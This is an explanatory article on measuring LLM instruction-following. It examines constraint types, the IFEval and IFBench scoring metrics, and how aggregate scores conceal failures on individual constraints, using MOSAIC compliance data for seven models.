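# Why instruction-following is not one capability: how compliance differs from one constraint to another

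## What counts as following an instruction, and what one capability would predict

In research on large language models (the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude), instruction-following means producing a response that meets the requirements in the prompt. Developers usually report it as a single score per model, alongside scores for mathematics and coding, and readers naturally take that score as a measure of one ability. This reading assumes that a model that reliably meets one requirement will tend to meet others too. Testing that assumption requires more precise terms than "instruction-following".

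### One prompt, five requirements

Suppose a bank's marketing team asks a model for an email promoting a savings account. The team wants the email as JSON, a text format that software can read, with a single field named "response". The body should consist of lists that use only dashes. The text should be formal, include the keywords "security" and "growth", and score between 70 and 80 on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a benchmark (a standard set of test prompts) built from requirements worded much like these.

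Two replies might each meet three of the five requirements but fail different ones. The first parses as JSON, contains both keywords and sounds like a bank, but it numbers its lists, and its long sentences put the Flesch score at 52. A copywriter could still be happy with it. The second uses dashes correctly, has easy sentences and contains both keywords, but its tone is chatty throughout, and it opens with "Here's your email!" before the JSON, so the bank's software can't read it.

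### Tasks, constraints and checkers

The task here is to write an email that promotes the account. A constraint is one checkable requirement on the response, separate from the task, such as the rule about dashes. A response either meets a constraint or does not. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats an instruction as a task description plus a set of constraints, and assigns each constraint a 1 if the response meets it and a 0 if it does not.

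The checker is whatever computes that 1 or 0, and it may be a short program. When a constraint cannot be checked with code, researchers use a model judge, a second language model that reads the response and decides whether it complies. For example, Purpura and colleagues give their judge the passage and a written criterion ("maintains a single, consistent, formal tone"). It returns a score out of ten, which they convert to a yes or a no.

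The choice of checker partly determines what the constraint is. For the dashes, a program can test whether each line begins with one. But JSON encodes a line break inside a text field as a backslash and the letter n, so the whole email may arrive as one long line that begins with a curly bracket. The program would then fail a perfect list if run on the raw output but pass it if run on the unpacked field. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the widely used benchmark IFEval, describes an email that must end "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold cause a plain text match to fail. The paper uses program-checked instructions because the standard behind a request for "a funny tone" is so unclear, and a model judge doesn't remove that difficulty.

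From these yes-or-no verdicts researchers build several different figures:

- The compliance rate is the share of responses that satisfy a given constraint, among responses to prompts that contained it.
- An aggregate score is any one number that averages compliance over many constraints or prompts.
- Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all individual constraints satisfied, pooled over prompts.
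- Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which every constraint was satisfied.

For the two replies to the bank, instruction-level accuracy is 6 out of 10 and prompt-level accuracy is zero. These names vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues call the all-or-nothing figure "instruction-level accuracy", and Purpura and colleagues use a name close to "prompt-level accuracy" for the share of constraints met within one response. The constraint load is the number of constraints a single response must satisfy, which is five in the bank example.

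Checking the output text doesn't always show whether a model has failed to follow an instruction. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points to process instructions such as "read each file individually", which leave no trace in the output that a checker could use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wants its assistant to follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with a higher-authority one, so a response that ignores a user's rule because the system's developer forbade following it does not count as a failure here. A code checker also tests only the letter of a rule, so an email with the stray last line "Security. Growth." passes the keyword check. By contrast, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* asks models to give weight to the "letter and spirit" of higher-authority instructions.

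### Compliance and task accuracy

Task accuracy, meaning whether the core output is right, is separate from compliance. An email that advertises 5.4% interest on an account paying 4.5% can satisfy all five of the bank's constraints and still mislead customers. An email that gives the right rate in a numbered list is accurate but non-compliant.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) scores following an instruction separately from answering correctly. Its "instructional accuracy" counts any answer of the type the instruction asks for, while exact-match accuracy counts only the correct answer. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia would get credit for instructional accuracy, because Sydney is a city, but not for exact match.

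*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts the same split into notation. A model M receives the task x joined to the constraints C and produces M(x ⊕ C). The model follows instructions if M(x ⊕ C) satisfies every constraint in C, and it succeeds at the task if J(M(x ⊕ C)) = 1, where J equals 1 for an output that solves x. These definitions allow an output to meet one criterion and fail the other.

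Following constraints and doing the task accurately are harder to separate than the notation suggests. One constraint in Purpura and colleagues' list requires product names, features and figures to be accurate, which looks a lot like task accuracy written as a rule. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for models that work as agents, also includes factual correctness among its semantic constraints. The separation is clear for constraints on dashes and word counts, but less clear for constraints on meaning.

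A high compliance rate can also reflect what the model would have done without the instruction. Qi and colleagues build what they call self-evident constraints by taking a correct answer that the model gave with no constraints, identifying a property it already has, such as its number of paragraphs, and adding that property to the prompt as a rule. More generally, default compliance is the rate at which responses satisfy a constraint when nobody asked for it. Bank emails tend to be formal anyway, so a formal tone is weak evidence that the model acted on a request for one.

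A control condition can show whether an agent would have done what an instruction asks without being told. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) runs the same coding task with and without a file that says to mark functions with the comment "// @tracked". A programmer is unlikely to write that comment by accident, which makes it a good thing to test. Most constraints that people care about ask for less unusual behavior, so compliance with them is harder to distinguish from coincidence.

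### Five kinds of constraint

| Kind | Example | Usual checker |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Return a JSON object; use only dashes for lists | Code that parses the object or inspects how each line begins |
| Lexical | Include "security" and "growth" | Code that searches for the words |
| Length | Stay under 100 words | Code that counts words, sentences or paragraphs |
| Readability | Score 70 to 80 on Flesch Reading Ease | Code that computes the formula |
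| Semantic | Keep a formal tone throughout | A model judge, or a person |

Zhang and colleagues call constraints that code can verify "hard" and the rest "soft". These labels refer to how a constraint is checked, not how difficult it is to satisfy, so a "soft" constraint may be easier to satisfy than a "hard" one.

Other researchers group the constraints differently. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024) puts length under format, while *MulDimIF* (2025) gives length its own category and puts keywords and punctuation under "content". Purpura and colleagues count the Flesch target as lexical. "Formatting" averages from two benchmarks may therefore cover quite different rules. Another reason to keep length and readability separate from keyword rules is that a word limit or a Flesch score depends on the entire response, while a keyword sits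 in one place, so they may make different demands on a model.

### Four tests

Researchers cannot measure a capability directly. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) uses the psychologist's term "construct" for a quantity that researchers infer from several imperfect measurements. The paper gives the simplest model of this inference: x = Lf + e. Here x is the list of one language model's scores, f is a shorter list of hidden capabilities, L records how strongly each score depends on each capability, and e is error.

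"One capability" is the case where f shrinks to a single number. With a term added for how easy each constraint is, the compliance rate of model m on constraint c becomes

rate(m, c) = d(c) + λ(c) · f(m) + error

where d(c) is the easiness of the constraint, f(m) is the model's instruction-following ability, and λ(c), always positive, is how much that ability helps with this constraint. If the idea is right in its strong form, four things should hold.

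1. Model order: models rank in the same order on every constraint.
2. Constraint order: constraints rank in the same order of difficulty for every model.
3. Transfer: training a model on some constraints raises its compliance with others.
4. Shared signals: the internal activity that marks compliance with one constraint also marks compliance with the rest.

Model order follows from the formula, since a higher f(m) raises every rate. Constraint order also requires λ to be about the same for all constraints. Suppose model A satisfies the JSON rule 95% of the time and the dash rule 90%, while model B manages 60% and 70%. A leads on both, but JSON is the easier rule for A and the harder one for B. A single ability can produce this pattern if it helps more with JSON than with dashes. Now suppose A satisfies the JSON rule 99% of the time and the Flesch target 50%, while B manages 90% and 70%. The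 Flesch target is harder for both models, so constraint order holds, but A leads on JSON and B leads on the Flesch target. No value of f can produce this reversal, so under the formula it could only come from error. Both cases contain a model-by-constraint interaction, which is the part of the variation in compliance that belongs to particular pairings of model and constraint, beyond how good the model is and how hard the constraint is overall.

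Real rankings will also change from one rule to another for reasons unrelated to skill. When every model scores near 100% on a rule, their order is mostly luck. Default compliance also affects the order. A model that habitually writes bullets as asterisks is less likely to follow the dash rule than one that habitually writes dashes, even if both are equally good at acting on requests.

To test transfer, researchers train a model on some constraints, such as keyword and length rules, and then measure whether it also gets better at following one that the training left out, such as a readability rule. If instruction-following is one capability, it should. But the improvement could also come simply from the model using the end of a long prompt more reliably.

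To look for signals shared across constraints, researchers examine activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) train probes, simple classifiers that predict from the activations whether a response meets its constraint. They compare specialist probes, each trained on one of nine constraints, with a general probe trained on all nine. They also test each specialist on the other constraints, and erase the information one probe relies on to see whether another gets worse. In one of their examples, "I live in a tiny house" passes when the request is to include the word "house" and fails when the request is to leave it out, so a probe that merely detected the word could not get both right. The comparison is meant to detect a representation of constraint satisfaction itself, distinct from the skill of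 counting words or recognising a sentiment.

### Why one failed test leaves the others open

Rankings are the easiest of the four tests to run because they need only published scores, but they can't stand in for the other three. They compare models with each other, so they can't replace probes, which examine what happens inside a single model.

Psychologists have faced a similar question about intelligence. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor summarises the pattern. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) stress in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that this does not imply a single intelligence module in the brain, and they give three possible explanations. There may be one general ability, any two tests may draw on some of the same basic processes (the "sampling" account), or separate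 abilities may help each other grow during development ("mutualism"). The simplest versions of mutualism and the one-factor model imply exactly the same covariances between tests, so test scores alone could not distinguish them, however many were collected.

Language models can also show the same pattern because of their training data. A company that spends heavily on instruction-following data probably covers formatting, keywords and tone together, so its models would lead on everything even if they learned each skill separately. Such models could pass the model-order test but fail on transfer.

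A failed test can also mislead, by making one capability look like several. Suppose one model follows instructions about JSON but not about dashes, and a second does the reverse. Neuropsychologists call the equivalent in patients a double dissociation, and have often taken it as near-direct evidence for separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature showing that double dissociations can also arise in distributed networks with no separable parts. The two models might also share a general signal for "this response is on track" but differ in a subsidiary skill, such as keeping a word count, in which case the model-order test would fail and the shared-signals test would pass.

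A weaker claim than "one capability", and arguably the more natural starting point, is that instruction-following combines a common factor with specific skills. This adds a term s(m, c) to the formula for whatever model m can do on constraint c that its general ability doesn't account for. The claim predicts that rankings agree loosely, that transfer is stronger between similar constraints, and that internal signals partly overlap. But almost any result would fit it unless its defenders say how large the common factor should be, so the size of the interaction is more informative than the fact that some rankings cross.

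Even a large common factor might not be instruction-following. Kearns requires discriminant validity, which means that measurements of one construct correlate more with each other than with measurements of other things. If compliance with the dash rule correlated no more closely with compliance on tone than with scores in history trivia, the common factor would be something like general performance on benchmarks. Model size is a likely cause, since larger models do better at most things. Ruling it out requires scores for the same models on tests without constraints.

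## How a single score conceals a failed constraint

The instruction-following score that developers report usually comes from IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues released in November 2023. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, such as writing at least 300 words, using no commas, wrapping the title in double angle brackets, or answering entirely in JSON. Zhou and colleagues built the prompts by adding one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request, using a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then editing the results by hand.

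In *M-IFEval*, which extends the benchmark to other languages, Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025) counted the constraints in each prompt of the English set. They found 305 prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three. That makes 834 constraints, or an average of 1.54 per prompt, and their separate counts for the 25 constraint types give the same total.

### Four scores from one set of responses

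For one response and one constraint, the program returns true or false. This is the strict verdict. The loose verdict gives the response several chances:

loose(response, constraint) = true if strict(T(response), constraint) is true for at least one of eight transformations T

The transformations combine three edits: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italics, deleting the first line, and deleting the last line. One of the eight possible combinations makes no edit, so a loose score can never be lower than the strict one.

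Loose scoring exists because models add lines like "Sure, here it is:". Under strict scoring, the comma in that line breaks a ban on commas. But loose scoring also passes replies with failures that matter. The bank's software couldn't read the reply that put "Here's your email!" before the JSON, yet that reply would pass the loose check if the greeting were on its own line. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a response that misses its word count but passes once the checker deletes the first line. They recommend the loose score only as a complement to the strict one.

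On IFEval, instruction-level accuracy is the number of satisfied constraints divided by the total of 834, and prompt-level accuracy is the number of prompts with every constraint satisfied divided by the total of 541.

Two ways of judging and two ways of counting produce four scores. The table below shows them for two models from the original paper and two from *STAIF* (2026). It includes results on IFBench, a harder benchmark built from 58 new constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether skill on the old constraints carries over to new ones.

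| Model and benchmark | Prompt-level, strict | Prompt-level, loose | Instruction-level, strict | Instruction-level, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 S, IFEval | 43.1% | 47.0% | 55.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4, IFEval | 76.9% | 79.3% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4.1, IFEval | 87.8% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4.1, IFBench | 38.7% | 43.8% | 42.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5, IFEval | 89.8% | 91.1% | 92.9% | 94.0% |
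| Gemini 2.5, IFBench | 39.7% | 50.3% | 43.0% | 52.5% |

The choice of score changes Gemini 2.5's result by about 4 points on IFEval and almost 13 on IFBench. It can also change how models rank. On the English prompts in Dussolle and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-4o is just ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet under strict scoring (88.6% to 88.1%) but behind it under loose scoring (91.2% to 93.0%).

For GPT-4 and PaLM 2 S, prompt-level accuracy adds little information to instruction-level accuracy, even though it looks like a tougher test. If a model satisfied every constraint with the same probability r, and its failures were independent, its prompt-level accuracy on IFEval would be (305r + 179r² + 57r³) / 541. Using each model's strict instruction-level score as r gives 76.4% for GPT-4 and 43.5% for PaLM 2 S, within half a point of the prompt-level scores Zhou and colleagues measured.

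Many researchers then average all four scores, which *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) calls the "standard evaluation protocol". Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the version in the UK AI Security Institute's library of tests, reports this average as "final accuracy":

final accuracy = ½ × (average prompt score) + ½ × (average constraint score)

The final score is the average of accuracy per prompt and accuracy per constraint, each of which averages strict and loose verdicts. The first failed constraint in a prompt lowers the score by ½ × (1/541 + 1/834), or about 0.15 percentage points, while a second failure in the same prompt lowers it by 0.06. Two models that break the same number of constraints can therefore get different final scores, depending on how their failures are spread across prompts.

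### How much one constraint weighs

Instruction-level accuracy is a weighted average of compliance rates. If n(c) is the number of prompts containing constraint c and r(c) is the model's compliance rate on it, then

instruction-level accuracy = sum over all c of (n(c) / 834) × r(c)

Zhou and colleagues built the prompts without tying n(c), the number of times a constraint appears, to how much users care about it. The ban on commas appears 66 times and the JSON rule 17 times, so the comma rule counts almost four times as much, even though invalid JSON can stop a program and a stray comma in a paragraph rarely does.

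A model that never produces valid JSON but does everything else perfectly would satisfy 817 of 834 constraints, for an instruction-level accuracy of 98.0%. It would fail 17 of 541 prompts, for a prompt-level accuracy of 96.9%. The average of the four scores would be 97.4%. Any of these scores would look excellent on a leaderboard, even though the bank could not use the model.

The table repeats the calculation for three other constraints. Its last column shows how uncertain each constraint's own compliance rate would be.

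| Constraint | Prompts | Instruction-level accuracy if the model always fails it | Prompt-level accuracy if the model always fails it | Standard error of its compliance rate, if the true rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use no commas | 66 | 92.1% | 87.8% | 4.9 points |
| Write a given number of words | 52 | 93.8% | 90.4% | 5.5 points |
| Return JSON | 17 | 98.0% | 96.9% | 9.7 points |
| Choose from listed options | 10 | 98.8% | 98.2% | 12.6 points |

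The same arithmetic gives the worst compliance rate that an instruction-level accuracy of A allows:

r(c) ≥ 1 − (1 − A) × 834 / n(c)

If A is 95%, the model must comply with the comma rule at least 37% of the time. For the JSON rule, the right-hand side is negative, so the model could score 95% without ever complying. The score alone would guarantee 90% compliance with the JSON rule only if it reached 99.8%.

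*GAPO* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a lopsided result like this for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, tested on a fifth of the IFEval prompts. The model scored 57.8% overall and 88.1% on formatting, but only 17.6% on punctuation. IFEval's only punctuation rule is a ban on commas, so the model obeyed that rule 3 times out of 17.

They also asked the same model to reason step by step before answering. The overall score was again 57.8%, and the category percentages imply that the model satisfied exactly 104 of 180 constraints both times, but not the same 104. Formatting fell from 37 of 42 to 33, while length rose from 11 of 26 to 14. Someone who cares about word counts might therefore prefer the second prompt, and someone who cares about formatting the first, but neither could tell that from the overall score. With so few items, though, both changes could be due to chance.

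### Too few prompts per constraint

Publishing the 25 rates separately would show which rules a model breaks, but IFEval has too few prompts of each type to measure most of those rates well. The standard error of a compliance rate r measured on n prompts is the square root of r(1 − r)/n. If a model returns valid JSON 80% of the time, the standard error on 17 prompts is 9.7 points, so the model could easily score anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. At the same rate, the standard error for all 834 constraints together is 1.4 points, or somewhat more after allowing for constraints that share a response.

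A perfect result isn't very reassuring either. A model that gets JSON right 90% of the time has about a one in six chance of passing all 17 prompts. Even after 17 passes, a true failure rate of 16% is just inside the usual 95% confidence limit. A bank sending thousands of emails a day would notice that many failures.

At a true rate of 80%, a benchmark would need 400 prompts per constraint to bring the standard error down to 2 points. With 25 constraints and one constraint per prompt, that would take 10,000 prompts. IFBench is further from that than IFEval. Its 300 prompts have at most two constraints each, spread over 58 types, which leaves about ten prompts per type at best. MOSAIC's samples are much larger, which is one reason to prefer it for comparing constraints.

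Running the same prompts again averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but it doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of prompts. If these 17 JSON requests are unusually easy for a model, its average score will stay too high however many times they are run.

### Eureka's breakdown by category

In *EUREKA*, an early Microsoft study that looked beyond the average, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran nine models on IFEval three times each and reported strict accuracy for each of the benchmark's nine categories. Those models are now outdated, but the pattern is still instructive. The strongest model in most families satisfied every constraint in 80% to 82% of prompts, but these models differed more by category than their similar overall scores suggested. Scores approached 100% for writing in a requested language and for content rules such as adding a postscript,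 and some models reached about 90% on punctuation and formatting, but scores for keywords and length stayed below 80%.

The breakdown also showed that some categories got worse as models improved overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the older Claude 3 Opus in most categories but worse in four, including punctuation and formatting. GPT-4o did worse than an earlier GPT-4 on formatting. A company that upgraded because of the overall score could have seen the new model break its formatting rules more often.

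Balachandran and colleagues found a similar problem with repeated runs. They sent 150 IFEval prompts to each model three times, with randomness turned down as far as the settings allowed. Gemini 1.5 Pro's pass-or-fail result changed between runs on 14% of the prompts, but the standard error of its overall score was only 0.44 points because the changes mostly cancelled out. Llama 3.1 70B's results were the same every time. The overall scores alone would not have shown that difference in reliability.

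Category scores are averages too, so they can hide the same kind of failure. IFEval's formatting category contains 157 constraints of six types, including JSON output, the number of bullet points, and a title in brackets. A model that failed every JSON request and met every other constraint would score 89% on formatting, about what the better models got in 2024.

Compliance rates for single constraints suggest that this problem occurs in practice. Dussolle and colleagues published these rates for eight models, averaged over the models and over four languages. The models followed the JSON rule 67.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any rule tested in all four languages. They followed another rule in the same category, dividing a response into marked sections, 97.6% of the time. The JSON rate is based on only 35 prompts, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a gap of 30 points is unlikely to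 be due to chance.

### What the average is good for

The case for one score is still fairly strong. IFEval is easy to run, since it needs only 541 responses and a program to check them, and two laboratories with the same settings should get nearly the same score. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* uses it partly because model judges can be fooled. That 2026 paper cites an experiment in which a "null model" that gave every prompt the same irrelevant response earned top scores on three benchmarks scored by model judges.

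The same trick would get a little credit on IFEval. A single lowercase English sentence without commas would satisfy every ban on commas, every request for lowercase and nearly every ban on particular words, which together make up about 18% of the constraints. It would also pass some of the maximum length limits, but it would fail most other constraints.

The score works well for coarse ranking. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) lists 66 models from the public leaderboard HELM, with IFEval scores from 56.7% to 95.1%. Sampling error is tiny compared with that range, and a model at 60% is very unlikely to be a better choice than one near the top for a task with many output rules. But the range is the narrowest of the four benchmarks in the paper. On each of the other three, the best and worst models are at least 63 points apart.

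An average can also show that a training method helped without showing why. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found that models trained on carefully selected subsets did worse on IFEval than a model trained on all the data, and concluded that instruction-following depends on broad coverage. That may well be right, in which case the losses should fall mainly on constraints the subsets left out. Checking this would require a separate score for each constraint.

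### Scores in 2026

By late 2026 the best IFEval scores had very little room left to improve. LLM Reference's *IFEval* page collects figures from developers' own model cards. Liquid AI reports 96.7% for LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, Sarvam reports 96.5% for a model with 105 billion, and LG reports 92.4% for K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion. Of the page's top 25 entries, only Sarvam's specifies both parts of the metric, prompt-level and strict. Two others specify only "loose". Some of the gap between LFM3 and K-EXAONE could therefore come from Liquid AI and LG reporting different versions of the metric.

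Sarvam's 96.5% means that its model fails about 19 of the 541 prompts, and only 17 of the prompts ask for JSON. A model that never produced valid JSON could still reach 96.9% at prompt level, which is above the highest score on the page, 96.8%. Nothing suggests that any of these models is that bad at JSON, but none of the published scores can rule it out.

Small differences between top scores mean even less. In *IndicIFEval*, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 321 of the English prompts. Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 95.3% and GPT-5 95.0%, so first and third place differ by only four prompts. They merged the 25 constraints into five groups because analysing them one by one "may yield fragmented insights". That is reasonable given how few prompts there are per constraint, but the grouped results don't show how reliably each model produces JSON.

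IFBench still separates models that IFEval no longer can. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge*, Gemma 4 E4B scores 87.9% on IFEval and 39.2% on IFBench. The two benchmarks can also rank models differently. Liquid AI's 3-billion-parameter model leads Qwen3.5-2B by almost 9 points on IFEval and trails it by 3 on IFBench, although a 3-point gap on 300 prompts could be noise.

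Larger models differ widely in their IFBench scores. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, published results in May from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1% and GPT-5.5 at 75.9%. The leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, even though Claude Opus 4.7 tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the company's index of general capability. IFBench therefore seems to measure something that general capability doesn't capture, which supports using the aggregate score. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that laboratories put more training effort into coding and tool use, and that instruction-following rarely improves as a side effect.

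A gap of at least 18 points between Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could come from slightly lower compliance everywhere or from near-total failure on a dozen of the 58 constraints. A customer could perhaps work around failures on a dozen constraints, but not lower compliance everywhere. Developers generally publish one number per benchmark, which can't distinguish between these cases. Pyatkin and colleagues gave more detail in 2025, when they published scores by category for models they had trained. One of the models they started from scored 25.5% on IFBench overall, but 45.3% on counting rules and 7.0% on rules about individual words. With results for every prompt, anyone could calculate the score for each constraint. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page is set up to publish those results, but it lists only one model.

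## Twenty-one constraints and seven models: the MOSAIC results

Purpura and colleagues at the American bank Capital One tested each of MOSAIC's 21 constraints in about 2,000 prompts, whereas IFEval tests its JSON rule in 17. MOSAIC therefore provides enough data to run the tests of model order and constraint order. The researchers presented their results in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, and concluded that compliance is "not a monolithic capability".

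### How the prompts were built

Each prompt asks for a marketing email, product review, FAQ entry or internal memo about one of eight products and services, such as a smartphone, a meditation app or a savings account. It also lists between 1 and 20 constraints from a pool of 21: six about formatting, five about words, two about sentences, five about meaning and three that the paper calls "business/legal".

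The constraints don't depend on the task. The rule about dashes has the same wording in a memo about earbuds as in an email about a credit card, so a constraint can't look hard merely because it always came with a hard task. Purpura and colleagues generated 765,472 prompts, with the constraints in many orders, and then drew a balanced sample of 4,000. In the sample, all list lengths from 1 to 20 appear about equally often, and so do all the constraints.

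The average prompt has 10.5 constraints, which makes about 42,000 instances in all, or 2,000 for each of the 21 constraints. At a true compliance rate of 80%, the standard error for each constraint is 0.9 points, compared with 9.7 for JSON on IFEval. The 0.9 points cover only chance differences between prompts of this sort, not the possibility that models behave differently on legal letters or recipes, since all the prompts come from the same 32 pairings of task and product.

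The paper's main measure, single constraint compliance, must be the same as the compliance rate. Its formula doesn't specify that only prompts containing the constraint count, but three models score 100% on a rule requiring a special marker at the start of the text. No model would write that marker unasked, so prompts without the rule must be excluded. "Single" means that the checker evaluates one constraint at a time, though the prompt usually contains many others.

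### The compliance rates

Purpura and colleagues ran the tests in November 2025. Their abstract mentions five models, but the results cover seven: two Llama models from Meta, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, DeepSeek-R1 8B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Labels such as "8B" and "70B" give the number of parameters in billions.

The table shows rates for eight of the 21 constraints, in percent. The last row is a plain average of all 21 rates, which the paper doesn't give but can be calculated from its results.

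| Constraint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mixtral 8x7B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with only dashes | 66.3 | 98.6 | 96.9 | 33.6 | 42.2 | 74.7 | 7.0 |
| Flesch Reading Ease of 70 to 80 | 60.2 | 80.5 | 77.4 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 77.7 | 41.7 |
| No unsupported superlatives | 74.6 | 69.0 | 72.9 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 73.0 | 66.0 |
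| No forbidden keywords | 99.6 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 90.6 | 99.9 | 74.8 | 91.1 |
| Paragraphs of 2 to 4 sentences | 81.6 | 88.1 | 87.2 | 62.1 | 64.0 | 90.6 | 87.4 |
| Body of 2 or 3 paragraphs | 84.8 | 80.8 | 76.1 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 57.2 | 94.5 |
| Respond in JSON | 99.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.95 | 99.1 | 97.2 |
| No contradictions | 99.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.95 | 100 | 100 |
| **Average of all 21** | **92.8** | **92.7** | **92.2** | **90.8** | **90.0** | **89.3** | **86.1** |

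Some of these results are what we would expect if instruction-following were a single capability. Every model scores above 97% on eight of the 21 constraints, including JSON. All seven models score between 66% and 79% on the superlatives rule, which bans words like "best" unless the text cites a source, and the rule is among the four hardest constraints for each of them.

The easiest constraints rank similarly across models, but the hardest do not. Llama 3.3 70B almost always follows the dash rule, while DeepSeek-R1 almost never does. That rule is the hardest of the 21 for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Gemini. The two Llama models do worst on superlatives, Claude on the Flesch target, and Mixtral on keeping the body to two or three paragraphs.

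Model size seems to matter little. Llama 3.3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but the two differ by at most 5.4 points on any constraint. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are about the same size but differ by 63 points on lists. One pair of Llamas is limited evidence, but their similarity suggests that training data or methods shape a model's pattern of failures more than size does.

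### Equal averages, opposite failures

The average scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B differ by 0.07 points, which is less than sampling error. But Llama leads by 32 points on dashed lists and by 20 on the Flesch target, while Claude leads by 19 on forbidden keywords and by 16 on a rule about addressing the reader with a template variable for their first name. Across all 21 constraints, the typical gap is 6 points.

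A bank choosing between Llama and Claude would want to know which rules its emails must follow. Llama would probably be ruled out if the bank's lawyers have banned certain words, since it fails on about one response in five, but Claude is the worse choice if the email template needs lists made with dashes.

Category averages can also hide differences between constraints. Purpura and colleagues report nearly equal formatting averages for Gemini (84.2%) and Mixtral (83.6%), but Mixtral scores 33 points higher on dashed lists, and Gemini scores 42 points higher on keeping the body to two or three paragraphs.

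Under the one-capability formula, only error could produce reversals like these. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* gives a more general rule for tests of people. If one hidden variable drives two measurements, and neither ever falls as the variable rises, the two can't rank people in contradictory orders. If they do, there are at least two hidden variables, or a measurement sometimes falls as the variable rises.

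The seven models form 21 pairs, and in 15 of them the model that is better at dashed lists is worse at avoiding forbidden keywords. A few of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but those between Llama 3.3 70B and Claude are many times larger than their standard errors.

The assumption that compliance rises with capability could still fail. A more capable model might break a rule more often because it prioritizes another instruction in the same prompt, which isn't quite the same as being less skilled at following the rule.

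### One constraint and the ranking

Claude has the highest average of the seven models, followed by the two Llamas, Qwen3, Gemini, Mixtral and DeepSeek-R1. The ranking changes if the rule about dashed lists is left out of the averages.

| Model | Average of 21 constraints | Average without dashed lists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.8% (1st) | 94.1% (1st) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.7% (2nd) | 92.4% (4th) |
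| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% (3rd) | 91.9% (5th) |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.8% (4th) | 93.7% (2nd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% (5th) | 92.4% (3rd) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 89.3% (6th) | 90.0% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 86.1% (7th) | 90.0% (6th) |

Only Claude has the same position in both rankings. Two of the changes don't mean much, because Gemini and Llama 3.3 70B have almost the same score in the second ranking, and so do DeepSeek-R1 and Mixtral. Qwen3's move from fourth to second is real, because it finishes more than a point ahead of Gemini and the standard error of an average is only about 0.1 points.

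Dashed lists count for 1/21 of instruction-following in the first ranking and for nothing in the second, and no fact about the models determines which weight is right. A company that never uses lists should prefer the second ranking, because the first would steer it away from Qwen3 for a fault it would never see. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* says that the Llama 3 family has the most consistent performance, which is fair for this set of constraints but depends a good deal on one of them.

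### How much of the variation belongs to the pairing

A two-way split of the variation puts a number on how uneven the models are. It starts by predicting each rate as if models and constraints had separate effects that simply add up:

predicted rate = constraint's average + model's average − overall average

For DeepSeek-R1 on dashed lists, this gives 59.9 + 86.1 − 90.6 = 55.4%, which is 48 points above the actual rate of 7.0%. For Llama 3.3 70B, it gives 62.1%, which is 37 points too low. The sum of the squares of these errors over all 147 rates measures the model-by-constraint interaction. The squared differences between constraint averages and between model averages, each counted once for every rate it applies to, measure the other two parts. The three parts add up to the total variation.

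The constraint accounts for 63% of the variation in compliance, the model for 2%, and the interaction between the two for 35%. Purpura and colleagues don't report this breakdown, but it can be computed from their results. The table below repeats the calculation with some of the data left out.

| Rates included | Constraint | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 constraints and seven models | 63% | 2% | 35% |
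| Without dashed lists | 72% | 2% | 26% |
| Without the eight constraints that every model meets at least 97% of the time | 52% | 4% | 44% |
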